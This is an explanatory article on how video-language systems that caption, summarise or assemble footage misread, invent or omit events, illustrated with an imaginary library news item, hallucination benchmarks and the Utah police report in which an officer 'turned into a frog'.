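# Errors by AI systems that describe or assemble footage, and how well human review catches them

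## How AI systems describe and assemble footage

Some AI systems describe existing footage, producing text or speech such as captions, a transcript, a summary or narration for blind viewers. Others assemble existing recordings into a new, shorter video, such as the recap before a new season of a series, a highlights reel, a short news video or a rough cut for an editor to refine. Neither job requires generating new pictures. An assembled video can still mislead its audience even if every frame is authentic, because the choice of shots, their order and the narration all affect what people think happened.

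Most of this software relies on a video-language model, which takes sampled video frames, sometimes with sound, and produces text about them. Streaming services use such models for summaries. Amazon, for example, produces text recaps of its series by analysing video segments together with subtitles or dialogue. In accessibility work, the models are used for audio description. W3C, the body that sets web standards, defines this in *Understanding SC 1.2.5 Audio Description (Prerecorded) (Level AA)* as narration added to a soundtrack to convey important visual details that the soundtrack alone does not. The narration covers actions, characters, scene changes and on-screen text, according to W3C's *Audio descriptions*. A blind listener usually cannot compare the narration with the picture, and so may accept a wrong description as fact.

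An imaginary news item can illustrate how AI systems describe and assemble footage. A local station broadcasts a two-minute item on a plan to close a town library. It opens on a crowd outside the town hall. Inside, the council leader promises that the library will stay open this year. A woman in a red coat comes forward with a petition, and a steward snatches it from her hand in less than a second. The woman then gives an interview on the steps. The item closes with footage of children reading in the library, which the station shot three years ago. The word ARCHIVE appears in small type in a corner of the screen, and the reporter explains that this was the library before the council cut its hours.

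### Describing: from frames to words

An AI system that describes footage usually samples frames from the video, encodes them as numbers, and passes those numbers to a language model together with the user's instruction. *Static or Dynamic* (2025), a paper on answering questions about video, describes this procedure.

The first step is sampling, because a video contains far more frames than a model can process with a reasonable amount of computation. At 25 frames a second, the library item has 3,000 of them. Google's *Video understanding*, the developer guide to its Gemini models, gives a default of one frame a second, which leaves 120, and warns that fast action, such as the snatching of the petition, may lose detail at that rate. One sampled frame shows the woman holding the sheet and the next shows the steward holding it, so the model never receives the frames that show what happened in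 between.

Frame rates differ a good deal between systems. *RVG-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models locate moments in video, lists the settings for each model it evaluated. Several open models take two frames a second, up to a maximum of 768 frames. Two others take 32 frames whatever the video's length, which for the library item means one every 3.75 seconds. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the test combines every four consecutive frames into one grid if a video is longer than 80 seconds, so the item would arrive as 30 grids. When a video exceeds the frame limit, designers can sample it less often or cut it short. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of video models, lowers the rate so that the frames still span the whole clip, which widens the gaps between them. The model in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which turns video into searchable numbers, sometimes keeps only the first frames, which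 would remove the library item's ending, including the archive pictures. Some models sample frames less evenly. The one in *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) adapts its rate to the motion in the video, from 1 to 16 frames a second, although one or two is typical.

An encoder then turns each frame into tokens, the numerical units a language model processes (a word, or part of one, is also a token). It divides the frame into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each, and another component converts these lists into the format the language model uses for text. This step also compresses the footage. The component in the Qwen3-VL models merges every two-by-two block of visual features into a single token, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Google's guide lists 66 tokens per frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise, plus 32 for each second of sound. The library item therefore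 comes to roughly 12,000 tokens at the low setting and three times as many at the high one.

How this affects small details depends on the size of the frame. *EchoingPixels* (2025) limited frames to about 105,000 pixels in its experiments with the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, with each token covering a square of 28 by 28 pixels. A high-definition frame has about two million pixels. When it is shrunk to fit, letters 30 pixels high would be just under 7 pixels high, and the whole word ARCHIVE would fill a token or two. The model may still recover the word, but if it does not, the last shot shows only children in a library, with no indication of when they were filmed.

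A model can receive sound in two ways. Speech-recognition software can produce a transcript, which is added to the prompt as text, or an audio encoder can turn the soundtrack into tokens. A transcript keeps the council leader's promise but loses the crowd noise and the speakers' tone of voice. Some models receive no sound, so they would miss the reporter's remark about the old pictures. In *RVG-Bench*, Qwen3.8-Flash and Seed2.0-Pro worked from pictures alone.

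The language model then writes its text one token at a time. *FastAV* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run, gives the rule:

$$y_t \sim p(y_t \mid X^{vis}, X^{aud}, X^{lang}, y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the next token; the three X terms are the tokens from the frames, the sound and the instruction; and y_<t is the text the model has already produced. At each step the model uses these inputs to assign a probability to every possible next token, and the software selects one. The probabilities depend on the frames and also on what the model learned in training about how such sentences usually run, and nothing in the rule ties a particular word to a particular frame. A sentence about the petition needs a verb, and the two stills do not supply one. "Hands" is a likely word between a woman with a petition and an official, so the draft says that she hands it to him, an action the pipeline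 has added to the footage. The added word then affects the probabilities of later words, and the next sentence may well say that the steward accepts the petition on the council's behalf. *Distorted or Fabricated?*, a survey of errors in these models by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), finds that expectations from training, and sometimes a dominant soundtrack, can override the visual evidence.

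Finished products add further stages to this core. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, built GenAD, which drafts audio description for YouTube videos. It samples about two frames a second, starts a new scene wherever consecutive frames differ enough, and transcribes the speech with a time for each word. OpenAI's GPT-4o then describes the video scene by scene, using a prompt that contains professional guidelines, the scene's transcript and the descriptions of earlier scenes. The earlier descriptions keep the account coherent, so that the woman in the red coat remains the same woman, but they can also carry a mistake about her from one scene into the next. A later pass shortens the descriptions to fit the pauses in the dialogue. In an item with as much talk as the library story, the scene with the petition might get six words. If a description cannot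 fit, the system may pause the video for it, but only if it classifies the content as necessary. A synthetic voice reads the result.

In September 2026 Google introduced an alternative to sampling footage at a fixed frame rate. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes an "agentic" mode in which Gemini searches the timeline and loads frames, audio or transcript for the passages relevant to the request, at a higher frame rate if needed. Such a system could resample the second in which the petition changes hands if something in its first pass marks that second as worth resampling. The risk is then that the system misses events in passages it never loads, rather than events that fall between frames. Google advises developers to start with this mode, but keeps the fixed rate as the default and still recommends it for short clips where speed matters,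 or where a task needs precision throughout the clip.

### Assembling: from descriptions to a cut

A system that describes footage handles one recording, but one that assembles footage may have to search a whole archive, and running all of it through a model for every request would cost too much. The common solution is to process the footage once, write a description of each clip, and work from the descriptions afterwards. In *HOMER*, Ji, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose a similar system for very long videos, which stores a few still frames per clip alongside written notes on people and events, and searches those. They observe that coarse records are easy to search but leave out fine detail.

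In *Clips2Story*, Wang, Xu and Dong (2026) built a complete assembly pipeline on this plan. For each clip, their software transcribes the speech, captions only the middle frame, and lists the objects and background it detects in that frame. The user types a keyword, and the system compares it with each clip's transcript and caption, keeping the closest matches up to a total of 15 minutes. A language model, GPT-5.2 in their version, receives the text about these clips but not the pictures, and returns an ordered list of clips with narration to join them. A synthetic voice reads the narration, a separate step finds pictures to run beneath it, and the software renders the video.

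In the library item, the petition scene runs from 0:50 to 1:15. Its middle frame, at about 1:02, comes some seconds after the snatch and might be captioned "a man holding a sheet of paper beside a woman in a red coat". The index would then not record the snatch, and a search for the confrontation may not find it. A producer who types "library saved" would get the council leader's promise, followed perhaps by a generated line about the families who will benefit. To illustrate that line, the system scores frames on how well they visually match the narration, and the shot of children reading matches it very well. The score doesn't use the shot's transcript, in which the reporter says that the pictures are old. Clips2Story also mutes the original sound of any footage it runs under narration, so viewers never hear the reporter's explanation.

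Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on text loses fine visual detail, and that a model optimising for a coherent narrative may turn factual footage into a misleading storyline. Their prompt asks the model for a mini-story with a "strong hook" and a "satisfying payoff", which is more suitable for a trailer than for footage of a council meeting. In their tests, they shuffled the clips, so the model had to infer the order from the descriptions. When they withheld the transcripts, the model's order showed almost no agreement with the original. Captioning the moving clip instead of its middle frame made little difference to their scores, but those scores measure how well the pictures and words match each other and the keyword, so a missing snatch would barely affect them.

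AI systems can also lose detail after they have described the footage. The editing system in *VideoAgent* (2026) prompts a model to shorten a detailed caption to no more than 50 words and condense specifics into broader concepts. A petition mentioned in the first caption might then become "a community event".

Other systems write the words first and then look for footage. The one in *Prompt-Driven Agentic Video Editing System* (2025) plans a storyboard, writes a voiceover for each part, and searches timestamped scene descriptions for shots to go with it. Amazon describes a similar process for its video recaps, in which the software identifies a season's main plot points, finds clips, and joins them under a generated voiceover. Because these systems choose shots to illustrate sentences that are already written, the closest available shot may not be evidence for its sentence.

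An early mistake in the index can therefore pass into the search, the order and the narration. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise linear pipelines for this in *Auto-Director*, and their own system checks the pictures again. A text search proposes five candidate shots, and a model rates each one using still frames as well as the caption. An automated critic then compares the draft with the script for up to three rounds, ordering a new search or a rewritten narration where they don't match. This should stop many bad matches, but it cannot recover a shot whose faulty caption kept it out of the five. The archive shot could also still pass, because its stills would show children reading in a library, which is all that the narration calls for. The system also crops footage around the main subject to fit the target screen, which on a phone might cut off the corner with the word ARCHIVE.

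Working from captions is common but not necessary. A model such as EmbeddingGemma 2 represents the video directly as numbers that a search can use, so a badly worded caption doesn't affect the search. The numbers still come from only a sample of the video's frames.

### Where a person can intervene

Few newsrooms let AI handle every step. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two professional television journalists made short news reels with an AI tool. They used it for the angle and the script, which they then edited, but not for the storyboard. A person can intervene at four points, the first before the system generates anything. At this stage, a producer can raise the frame rate for a scene with quick movement, supply names and dates, or exclude certain shots. Labelling the last shot of the library item "three years old" takes a moment, and it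 gives the system a fact that a reviewer might not be able to recover later from the pictures.

Reviewers can next catch errors in the draft, which may be a summary, a script or a storyboard. Clips2Story has a prototype screen where the user can reorder, replace or remove clips before rendering. Reviewers can then check the finished cut, which combines pictures, voice and sound. Once the video is public, the publisher can only correct or withdraw it, often after outsiders point out a mistake. FlowingData reports that a games publication noticed a wrong date in Amazon's recap of the series *Fallout*.

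Human review means a person's check of AI output before anyone publishes it or relies on it. Google calls human evaluation essential for limiting harm from its models' output. The term covers two activities. In the first, a reviewer reads only the draft and can notice clumsy phrasing, a contradiction, or a claim that conflicts with something they know. In the second, review against the source, the reviewer compares the output with the original footage or text. The editing screen that Do and colleagues built for audio description supports this by playing the video with the descriptions in place and highlighting the active one. Rereading "She hands the petition to the steward" won't reveal an error, but an editor who plays the item at 0:58 might see that the petition was snatched.

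An editor can easily mistake watching an assembled video for checking the source footage. The finished cut shows only the footage that the system selected, in the system's order and partly without its original sound. The children appear on screen reading, as the narration implies, but the editor has to open the station's original item and listen to the reporter to learn that the pictures are three years old.

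## Misreading, invention and omission as distinct errors

Suppose a system drafts this description of the library item: "A woman in a red coat hands a petition to a steward. Councillors vote on the closure. The woman speaks to a reporter outside." "Hands" is wrong, because the steward snatched the petition. Nobody votes in the item. The description also leaves out the news, which is the council leader's promise to keep the library open this year.

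A misreading wrongly describes something in the footage, such as an action, a person or the order of events. An invention, which most researchers call a hallucination, is a statement that nothing in the footage supports. An omission leaves out a detail that the account needs to represent the footage accurately. The three are often easiest to tell apart by how they are corrected, because an editor fixes a misreading by changing words, an invention by deleting them and an omission by adding some.

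Whether something counts as an omission depends on what the account is for, since every description leaves out nearly everything in the picture. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, examined eight widely used collections of captioned video and found that most had no detailed policy on what annotators should include. Some captions covered only the subject and its actions, others only the scene or the camera movement. They then worked with more than 100 film and game professionals to write a specification that includes details such as camera shake and changes of focus. A caption that ignores camera shake is deficient by that standard, but the same gap is harmless in a news summary. Without an agreed standard, two reviewers can disagree about whether a draft omits anything.

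### How researchers divide the errors

An older distinction in research on text generation separates intrinsic errors, which contradict the input, from extrinsic errors, which the input neither contradicts nor supports. For a video description, the input is the footage. "Hands" is an intrinsic error because the scene visibly contradicts it. A sentence saying the library opened in 1968 would be extrinsic, because nothing in the item indicates the building's age. Misreadings are always intrinsic. Inventions are mostly extrinsic, but an invented event can also contradict the footage, for instance if the draft says the steward returns the petition but the footage shows him walking off with it. The distinction doesn't cover omissions because it applies only to statements.

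*Distorted or Fabricated?*, the survey by Huang and colleagues mentioned earlier, sorts video hallucinations by how the model fails. In "dynamic distortion", the model detects the right people and objects but misrepresents how they behave over time, or confuses one with another. Errors of "spatiotemporal dynamics" put events in the wrong order, misstate how long an action lasts, or miscount a repeated one. A draft that placed the interview on the steps before the petition scene would make this kind of error. "Referential inconsistency" merges people or scenes that the footage keeps apart, and might have the woman presenting her petition in the library, among the children.

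Content fabrication, their other main type, covers output with no basis in the picture. It can be context-driven, when a model infers an action from an object or an event from a setting. For example, it may see a kitchen and report cooking. The vote in the library draft is this kind of error if the model inferred it from the council meeting. In "audio-visual conflict", the model relies more on the sound than on the picture. It may hear birdsong and describe a singing bird that never appears, or hear a cheerful voice and describe a neutral face as excited. Only three of the 19 tests that Huang and colleagues list address such conflicts, and all three use short clips.

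The two main types of error differ in whether the video contains visual evidence for the claim. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that reports a person standing up. The error is dynamic distortion if the video shows the person sitting down and the model has reversed the movement, and content fabrication if no such movement is visible.

These types roughly match misreading and invention, but the terms are not interchangeable. The survey concentrates on errors specific to video, so it has no obvious place for a draft that made the red coat blue, although that is a misreading. It also has no category for omission, even though two of the tests it lists, ARGUS and NOAH, cover it. NOAH inserts an out-of-place clip into a video and tests whether a model ignores it and instead reports an event that suits the surrounding story. A single lapse can then produce both an omission and an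 invention.

The survey is also inconsistent about what counts as a hallucination. Its definition requires output that contradicts the video, but its category of content fabrication includes claims that only go beyond the video. In another of the tests, a watermelon stays whole after a shot hits it, and a model may report that it breaks. Huang and colleagues class this as fabrication because the model relies on a learned association instead of the picture. For an editor it is a misreading, because the melon is on screen and the draft describes its condition incorrectly. Sorting errors by mechanism helps developers decide what to fix in the model, but a reviewer usually cannot tell why a sentence is wrong and needs to know where to look.

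### Cases that strain the definitions

If the library did open in 1968, the sentence is true, and by the survey's definition it is not a hallucination, because it contradicts nothing. It still counts as an invention here, because the model could have produced a wrong date just as fluently, and a reviewer who has only the footage could not tell the difference. An editor who finds the date in the council's records can keep the sentence, with the records as its source.

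Inferences are harder to judge, because all description involves some. A fair test is whether the footage also fits another ordinary explanation. The woman brings the petition and gives an interview afterwards, so a draft might state that she organised it. She probably did, but she could also be a neighbour bringing it for the organiser. Unless the interview confirms that she organised it, the statement is an invention. Describing her as "a woman carrying a petition" is safer and loses little.

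Mood words such as "tense" don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Cen and colleagues treat subjective description as a separate fault, and give "inspiring" as an example of a word on which other annotators may not agree. Their specification allows only what a viewer can observe. That suits the precise captions they want, but a recap of a thriller should convey some mood. A reviewer can check whether the footage supports the word. The snatched petition, with raised voices around it, would justify "tense". If everyone in the room were laughing, the word would be a misreading, and if the system had based it only on the fact that councils argue about closures, it would be an invention. Where the evidence is mixed, the word is an opinion, and the editor can replace it with a description of what happened.

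A summary can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a summary might say that the council leader promises the library will stay open, a woman comes forward with a petition, she later gives an interview, and children read in the library. A reviewer who checks each statement against the item will pass all four. But the summary leaves out the snatching of the petition, so readers will suppose that the meeting went peacefully. It also leaves out the word ARCHIVE, so they will think the last shot is current. Both details are easy to miss on screen, so a detail's prominence is a poor guide to whether a summary can leave it out. In the extreme case, a summary of a crash video can describe the road and the cars correctly without mentioning the crash.

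### The officer who turned into a frog

A police case from Utah shows how difficult a real error can be to classify. Software that writes police reports from body-camera recordings produced one in which a Heber City officer turned into a frog. FOX 13's local television report *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* made the case public in December 2025. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the software had picked up a Disney film, *The Princess and the Frog*, playing in the background. The story spread in January 2026, when Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* attributed the error to the film's dialogue.

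If that explanation is right, the error is probably a misreading, because the software transcribed the words correctly but assigned them to the wrong source. One such product, Axon's Draft One, transcribes the audio of a body-camera video, and a language model then turns the transcript into a first-person narrative for the officer (ACLU, 2024). A transcript can contain every word of a film correctly without recording that the words came from a television. A language model that receives lines about someone becoming a frog, along with an instruction to write the officer's account, may well write that the officer became a frog.

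The transcript would be needed to confirm this reconstruction. If it held only a few stray words about frogs, and the language model supplied the transformation from what it had learned about the film, the central event was an invention. The OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah*, a short machine-written entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, blurs the difference between misreading and invention by describing the same error as both "misinterpreting" and "hallucinating".

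Heber City was testing two tools, so whether the tool worked from sound alone depends on which one it was. Draft One uses only audio, according to both Axon and EFF, a digital-rights group. Its rival Code Four uses audio and video, according to *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) in The Park Record, the local newspaper. FOX 13 did not attribute the frog to either product. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* (2026) and the OECD entry both name Draft One, but they draw on press coverage of the incident and neither settles the point. The error looks like the audio-visual conflict that Huang and colleagues describe if the tool was Code Four, but Draft One would have had no picture for the sound to override.

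Even the origin of the story is uncertain. In late October, before Heber City's trial began, its police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about a very similar text from the police in West Jordan, where his son-in-law works. In that version a magic book also appeared and granted wishes, and the television was showing "Harry Potter". There may have been two such texts, or one that changed in the retelling.

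The text was almost certainly a draft. Law Officer's *Did A Police Officer Turn Into A Frog?* (2026) describes it as one, and Axon states that an officer must review and approve a Draft One narrative before submitting it. The OECD entry places the error in "an official police report", but neither FOX 13 nor Axios reports that anyone filed the text.

The error was easy to notice because it was absurd. Sever recalled thinking that the West Jordan text looked like an officer's own work until he reached the frog, which a reader could reject without playing the recording. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the same fault might have attributed a threat to a suspect, and an officer skimming the draft would have had no such warning. When FOX 13 watched the department stage a mock traffic stop, the resulting report was fairly normal but still needed corrections.

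Draft One has an optional setting that inserts absurd or otherwise obvious errors into the draft, which the officer must correct before continuing. This can reveal whether an officer has read the text, but an officer can remove such errors without opening the recording. Heber City did not use the setting during its trial, according to The Park Record. By May 2026, Sever rated the AI reports above those his officers used to write, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026). He had reviewed some of them, but a well-written report can still attribute words to the wrong person.

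### What each error asks of a reviewer

With a misreading, the reviewer at least has a claim to compare with the footage. The sentence about the petition names two people and an object, so the reviewer can find that moment in the item and play it, though a still frame may not show which action took place. Merged identities take longer to find because the description may look right in each scene, and the mistake appears only when the reviewer compares two scenes some minutes apart. A reviewer looking at the correct frame may still miss an error. Cen and colleagues report that both people and models mistake a hand on the right side of the frame for the subject's right hand when it is the left.

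To reject an invention such as "Councillors vote on the closure", a reviewer has to check all the pictures and sound and find no vote. That takes two minutes for the library item, but could take an evening for raw footage of a whole council meeting. Timestamps in the draft, such as those in the report that FOX 13 saw, can narrow the search. The reviewer also has to avoid mistaking a near match, such as a few raised hands in the audience, for a vote.

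Reviewers cannot find an omission by rereading the draft or checking each sentence, because the missing material is not in the text. They need a source other than the draft for what the footage contains, either the footage itself or a list of what the account should cover. Cen and colleagues built their captioning procedure on such a list. People first label visual features that writers easily miss, a model drafts a caption from the labels, and a reviewer then writes down what is wrong or missing.

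Draft One marks some gaps with bracketed prompts asking the officer for details that the software is set up to request, such as a suspect's appearance, which the audio may not reveal. If someone silently shoves another person, though, the transcript may contain no trace of it, and the draft may have no prompt for it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* advises officers to ask questions at the scene and repeat people's answers aloud so that the transcript captures more.

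An officer who was present may remember the shove anyway. By default, Draft One adds a statement in which the officer confirms that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". This makes the officer's memory the standard for accuracy, even though the recording is available. An editor who works with another station's footage has no memory of the event, and can find out what a draft leaves out only by watching the footage or asking someone who was there.

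## Why models report events the footage does not show

A model may write that a woman in a red coat handed over her petition when the footage shows someone snatching it from her. The software may have sampled no frame of the snatch, or the model may have had such a frame and still described what people usually do with petitions. Sampling more frames helps only in the first case. Researchers separate such causes by changing one thing about the footage, such as its last second or its soundtrack, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

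### Events that fall between frames

Software that takes one frame every T seconds catches some short events and misses others, depending on where they fall. If an event lasts d seconds and is equally likely to begin at any point between two frames, the chance that at least one frame catches it is

$$P(\text{caught}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

A system that samples one frame a second has a 40% chance of capturing an impact that lasts 0.4 seconds. The chance is 80% at two frames a second, and capture is certain at 2.5 or more. If the system takes only 32 frames from the two-minute library item, the chance is about 11%. With eight frames, a setting some researchers use, it is under 3%.

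A single frame of an event may not be enough to identify it. If someone snatches a sheet of paper from a woman, one frame from the middle of the snatch shows two people with their hands on the paper, which looks much like a handover. Two frames from within the snatch would show which way the paper is moving and how fast, but the software can get two only if the snatch lasts longer than the interval between frames. To be sure of getting two frames of a 0.4-second snatch, it has to sample at least five frames a second. The frames before and after the snatch may still help, for instance if they show the woman reaching after the paper.

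The formula gives a probability across many events, not across repeated runs on the same event. Software with fixed settings samples the same frames each time, so running it again on the same file misses the same moments. An editor who suspects a missed event has to raise the frame rate or submit a shorter clip.

Models also report absent events when frames are sampled densely, so missing frames cannot be the whole explanation. In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten open video-language models on clips averaging 8.3 seconds. They gave each model 32 frames per clip because performance typically peaks between 16 and 32 frames. That is about one frame every quarter of a second, so an event lasting 0.4 seconds would appear in at least one. The models still affirmed a large share of actions that the clips did not contain.

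### The pull of the usual action

MoHallBench traces many of these errors to priors, which are what a model expects from its training before it processes the particular footage. Nobody can read a prior directly out of a model, so the test uses a stand-in. Chen and colleagues counted how often actions go with objects in Charades, an existing collection of labelled videos, and calculated the probability of a verb v given an object o:

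$$P(v \mid o) = \frac{N(o,v)}{\sum_{v'} N(o,v')}$$

N(o,v) is the number of times the verb occurs with the object, and the sum below the line covers every verb that occurs with it. A high value may only mean that the verb is common everywhere, as "hold" is. They therefore added pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the verb's frequency with this object to its frequency overall:

$$\text{PMI}(o,v) = \log \frac{P(v \mid o)}{P(v)}$$

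PMI is positive if the object makes the verb more likely than usual, zero if it makes no difference and negative if it makes the verb less likely. The following table uses invented counts for a collection of 10,000 labelled actions, 200 of which involve a petition. The PMI values use natural logarithms.

| Verb | Count with a petition | P(v given petition) | Count overall | P(v) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
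| hold | 70 | 0.35 | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| hand over | 60 | 0.30 | 500 | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| sign | 60 | 0.30 | 100 | 0.01 | 3.40 |
| snatch | 2 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.69 |

A model with these expectations and no clear view of the event would favour "hand over" to "snatch" by thirty to one. "Snatch" also has a positive PMI, because snatching, though rare, is slightly more common with petitions than in general. PMI alone would be a poor guide to what a model is likely to write.

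Chen and colleagues built the test by finding actions that had a high probability and a positive PMI but were absent from a given clip, then asking models whether the clip showed them. For comparison, they asked about actions that did occur but were unusual for the object. They made similar questions from actions that go with 15 kinds of scene and from actions that usually precede or follow one another.

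### Why the questions come in pairs

One weakness of yes-or-no tests is that many models tend to answer yes. Suppose a test has 100 questions about things the footage shows and 100 about things it does not. A model that always answers yes scores 50% without using the footage. If each question about something present is paired with one about something absent, and a pair counts only when both answers are right, the same model scores zero. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

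VideoHallucer, a test from 2024, has 976 pairs of questions, each with a basic question and one that contains a hallucination. When Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran it for *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 52.0% of the pairs correctly. Two older models, Video-LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, got 27.9% and 26.4%, hardly better than chance.

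MoHallBench instead pairs questions with opposite wordings, such as whether the video shows someone diving and whether it shows no one diving. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself. On clips without the action, a model that always answers yes averages exactly 50% across the two wordings, so a score well below 50% means the model is biased toward the wrong answer, not merely guessing.

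The open model Qwen3-VL-8B fell well below that line as priors grew stronger. Its average dropped from 57.3% for the absent actions least associated with the object on screen to 22.9% for those most associated with it. It also dropped from 66.2% to 48.6% as the absent actions suited the scene better, and from 40.8% to 18.4% as they became more strongly associated with an action that usually comes before or after them. The last two declines were not perfectly steady.

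A model can be good at recognising actions in footage and still often fail to reject actions that are absent. On the questions about objects, InternVL3-8B averaged 83.6% for actions that were present and 38.7% for those that were absent. It got both wordings right 27.9% of the time, compared with 36.8% for Perception-LM-8B, the best of the ten models on this part. A developer who reports only how many real actions a model finds would miss this weakness.

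Counterintuitively, among absent actions that were highly probable for the object, Qwen3-VL-8B did best on those with a high PMI. It averaged 67.3% on these, compared with 21.9% for a middling PMI and 30.3% for a low one. In the invented table, the model would be less likely to claim wrongly that someone signs the petition than that someone holds it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a distinctive action needs stronger visual confirmation, whereas "pick up" or "put down" fits almost any scene. If they are right, the generic verbs in a draft deserve as much checking as the distinctive ones, though few reviewers would think to start with them.

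### Endings supplied by the model

The ten models tested on MoHallBench did worst when a clip stopped just before an expected outcome. These clips show 11 kinds of movement with predictable endings, such as diving and throwing, with every frame from the outcome onwards removed. The best model, Tarsier2-7B, answered 29.1% of the pairs in this test correctly, and InternVL3-8B answered 5.5%.

Chen and colleagues then cut diving clips at different points and asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether the diver enters the water. Every clip ended before the diver reached the water, so the correct answer was always no. Averaged over the two wordings of the question, the model's accuracy was 80.4% when the clip stopped a tenth of the way through the dive, 27.6% at 30%, and 5.9% at 50%, when the diver was in the air. By 70%, the model was almost always wrong. The longer clips showed more of the dive, which only made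 the entry more predictable.

A model that says a mid-air diver lands in the water is arguably right about the event, even if the clip ends before the landing. Other outcomes are less certain, since a punch can miss and a council can adjourn before it votes. Editors often cut a shot just before its outcome, so a model that fills in outcomes may report a blow or a vote that the footage does not show.

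The wording of the request matters too. When the researchers asked for a description of the clip instead of a yes or no, Tarsier2-7B included the missing ending in only 5.7% of its descriptions, although it had failed most of the question pairs. The other nine models included it in 36.0% to 66.8% of theirs. A leading question can apparently make a model report an ending that it would have left out of a description, which is a reason for caution if an editor checks a draft by asking the same model "Does he hit him?"

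Some errors on the benchmark come less from expectation than from difficulty telling similar things apart. Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on absent actions dropped from 61.5% to 12.5% as the clips looked more like ones that contained the action. It also confused related actions, such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation and the Heimlich manoeuvre. A higher frame rate or a closer shot may prevent these misreadings.

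### Footage that defies expectation

Ordinary footage is a poor test of whether a model recognises an event or guesses it from context. If a video shows someone cooking in a kitchen, a model can give the right answer by recognising the cooking or by guessing from the kitchen. Several groups have therefore collected or made footage in which guessing from context gives the wrong answer.

EventHallusion, another test from 2024, checks whether models report what a scene leads them to expect instead of what it shows. Its 397 videos fall into three groups: 109 show rare events throughout, 193 mix rare events with common ones, and 95 come with questions that suggest an event the video doesn't contain. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on EventHallusion's yes-or-no questions, using eight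 frames per video. The model got 96.1% right in the group with misleading questions but only 62.3% where the events were rare throughout. It seems to have been much better at rejecting false suggestions than at recognizing unusual events. That is a drawback for news work, since events often make the news because they are unusual.

NOAH, mentioned earlier for its out-of-place clips, tests whether the surrounding story leads a model to misreport what a clip shows. Because the researchers insert the clip, they know what the video contains at that point and what the story would lead a model to expect. In the library item, the equivalent would be ten seconds of a wedding between the council leader's promise and the petition. The researchers edited about 9,000 videos this way, which gave more than 60,000 test items. The best score that Huang and colleagues list for NOAH is 66.8%, by Google's Gemini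 2.5 Flash.

The earlier example of a watermelon that survives a gunshot comes from VideoHallu, a test that uses AI-generated clips because real cameras rarely record such things. In *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.2% on this test and InternVL3-9B scored 26.5%. Priors may not be the only cause of these low scores. Generated video has flaws, so a model could also fail because the picture is hard to interpret.

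In *VERHallu*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by using the "Mr. Bean" comedies, in which real people do strange things for reasons that the scene makes clear. Annotators cut 574 clips from the comedies and wrote questions about what caused an event, what followed it and what else happened during it. Each question had one correct answer and four tempting wrong ones. Two of the wrong answers fit both the picture and the question, and the other two fit only the question, so the researchers could see which kind of expectation had misled a model. Most of the 14 open models scored below 40%, while guessing would score about 20%.

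Another part of *VERHallu* keeps the question but replaces the clip with an unrelated one. The right response is that the video does not contain the answer. A model that picks a plausible explanation anyway must have got it from the wording. Anyone can test a summarising tool the same way by giving it one video and asking about events in another.

### Sound taken as proof of sight

Sound can also lead a model to report events that the footage does not show. CMM, a 2024 test with about 1,200 clips, includes some in which a prominent sound has no visible counterpart, such as thunder without lightning. Models have to say whether the video shows the missing event. This isolates the influence of sound, because nothing in the picture would lead a model to report lightning.

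In the scores Huang and colleagues reproduce, the best performer, Gemini 1.5, reached 88.4% for perception but 64.2% for resisting hallucinations. These figures cover every kind of question in the test, and the model dates from 2024. The gap resembles the one on MoHallBench, where recognition scores were also well above rejection scores.

In the library item, a model with access to the soundtrack may detect shouting from the crowd at 0:58 and report that people in the room are on their feet. A system that receives only a transcript cannot make that error, but it may report an event that a speaker only mentioned. If the council leader says "we will vote on this next month", for example, the summary may include a vote that has not taken place.

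### Too much weight on one frame

A model may receive the relevant frame and give it hardly any weight. As it produces each word, a language model assigns numerical weights, called attention, to the tokens it has received. Liu and colleagues added up these weights for each frame and found that some models concentrate them on a single position, which the researchers call the anchor frame. Of the eight frames in a video, Video-LLaVA favoured the first and LLaVA-NeXT-Video the seventh.

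To check whether the models favoured the anchor frame because it was the most informative, the researchers replaced it with a black image. The models still gave most weight to the same position, so the preference comes from the model and not from the video. In the library item, the first frame shows the crowd outside the town hall, and Video-LLaVA would rely on it whatever happened indoors. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar preference for early frames in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

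Attention weights alone don't prove that the anchor frame causes errors, but a second experiment gives stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues hid one frame at a time from most layers of LLaVA-NeXT-Video's language model and tested the model on VideoHallucer. Hiding the anchor frame raised accuracy from 27.1% to 29.3%, whereas hiding a random frame lowered it to 26.6%. Losing the frame the model relies on most would be expected to reduce accuracy, so the improvement supports their explanation. However, a gain of only 2.2 points suggests that the anchor frame accounts for a small part of the errors.

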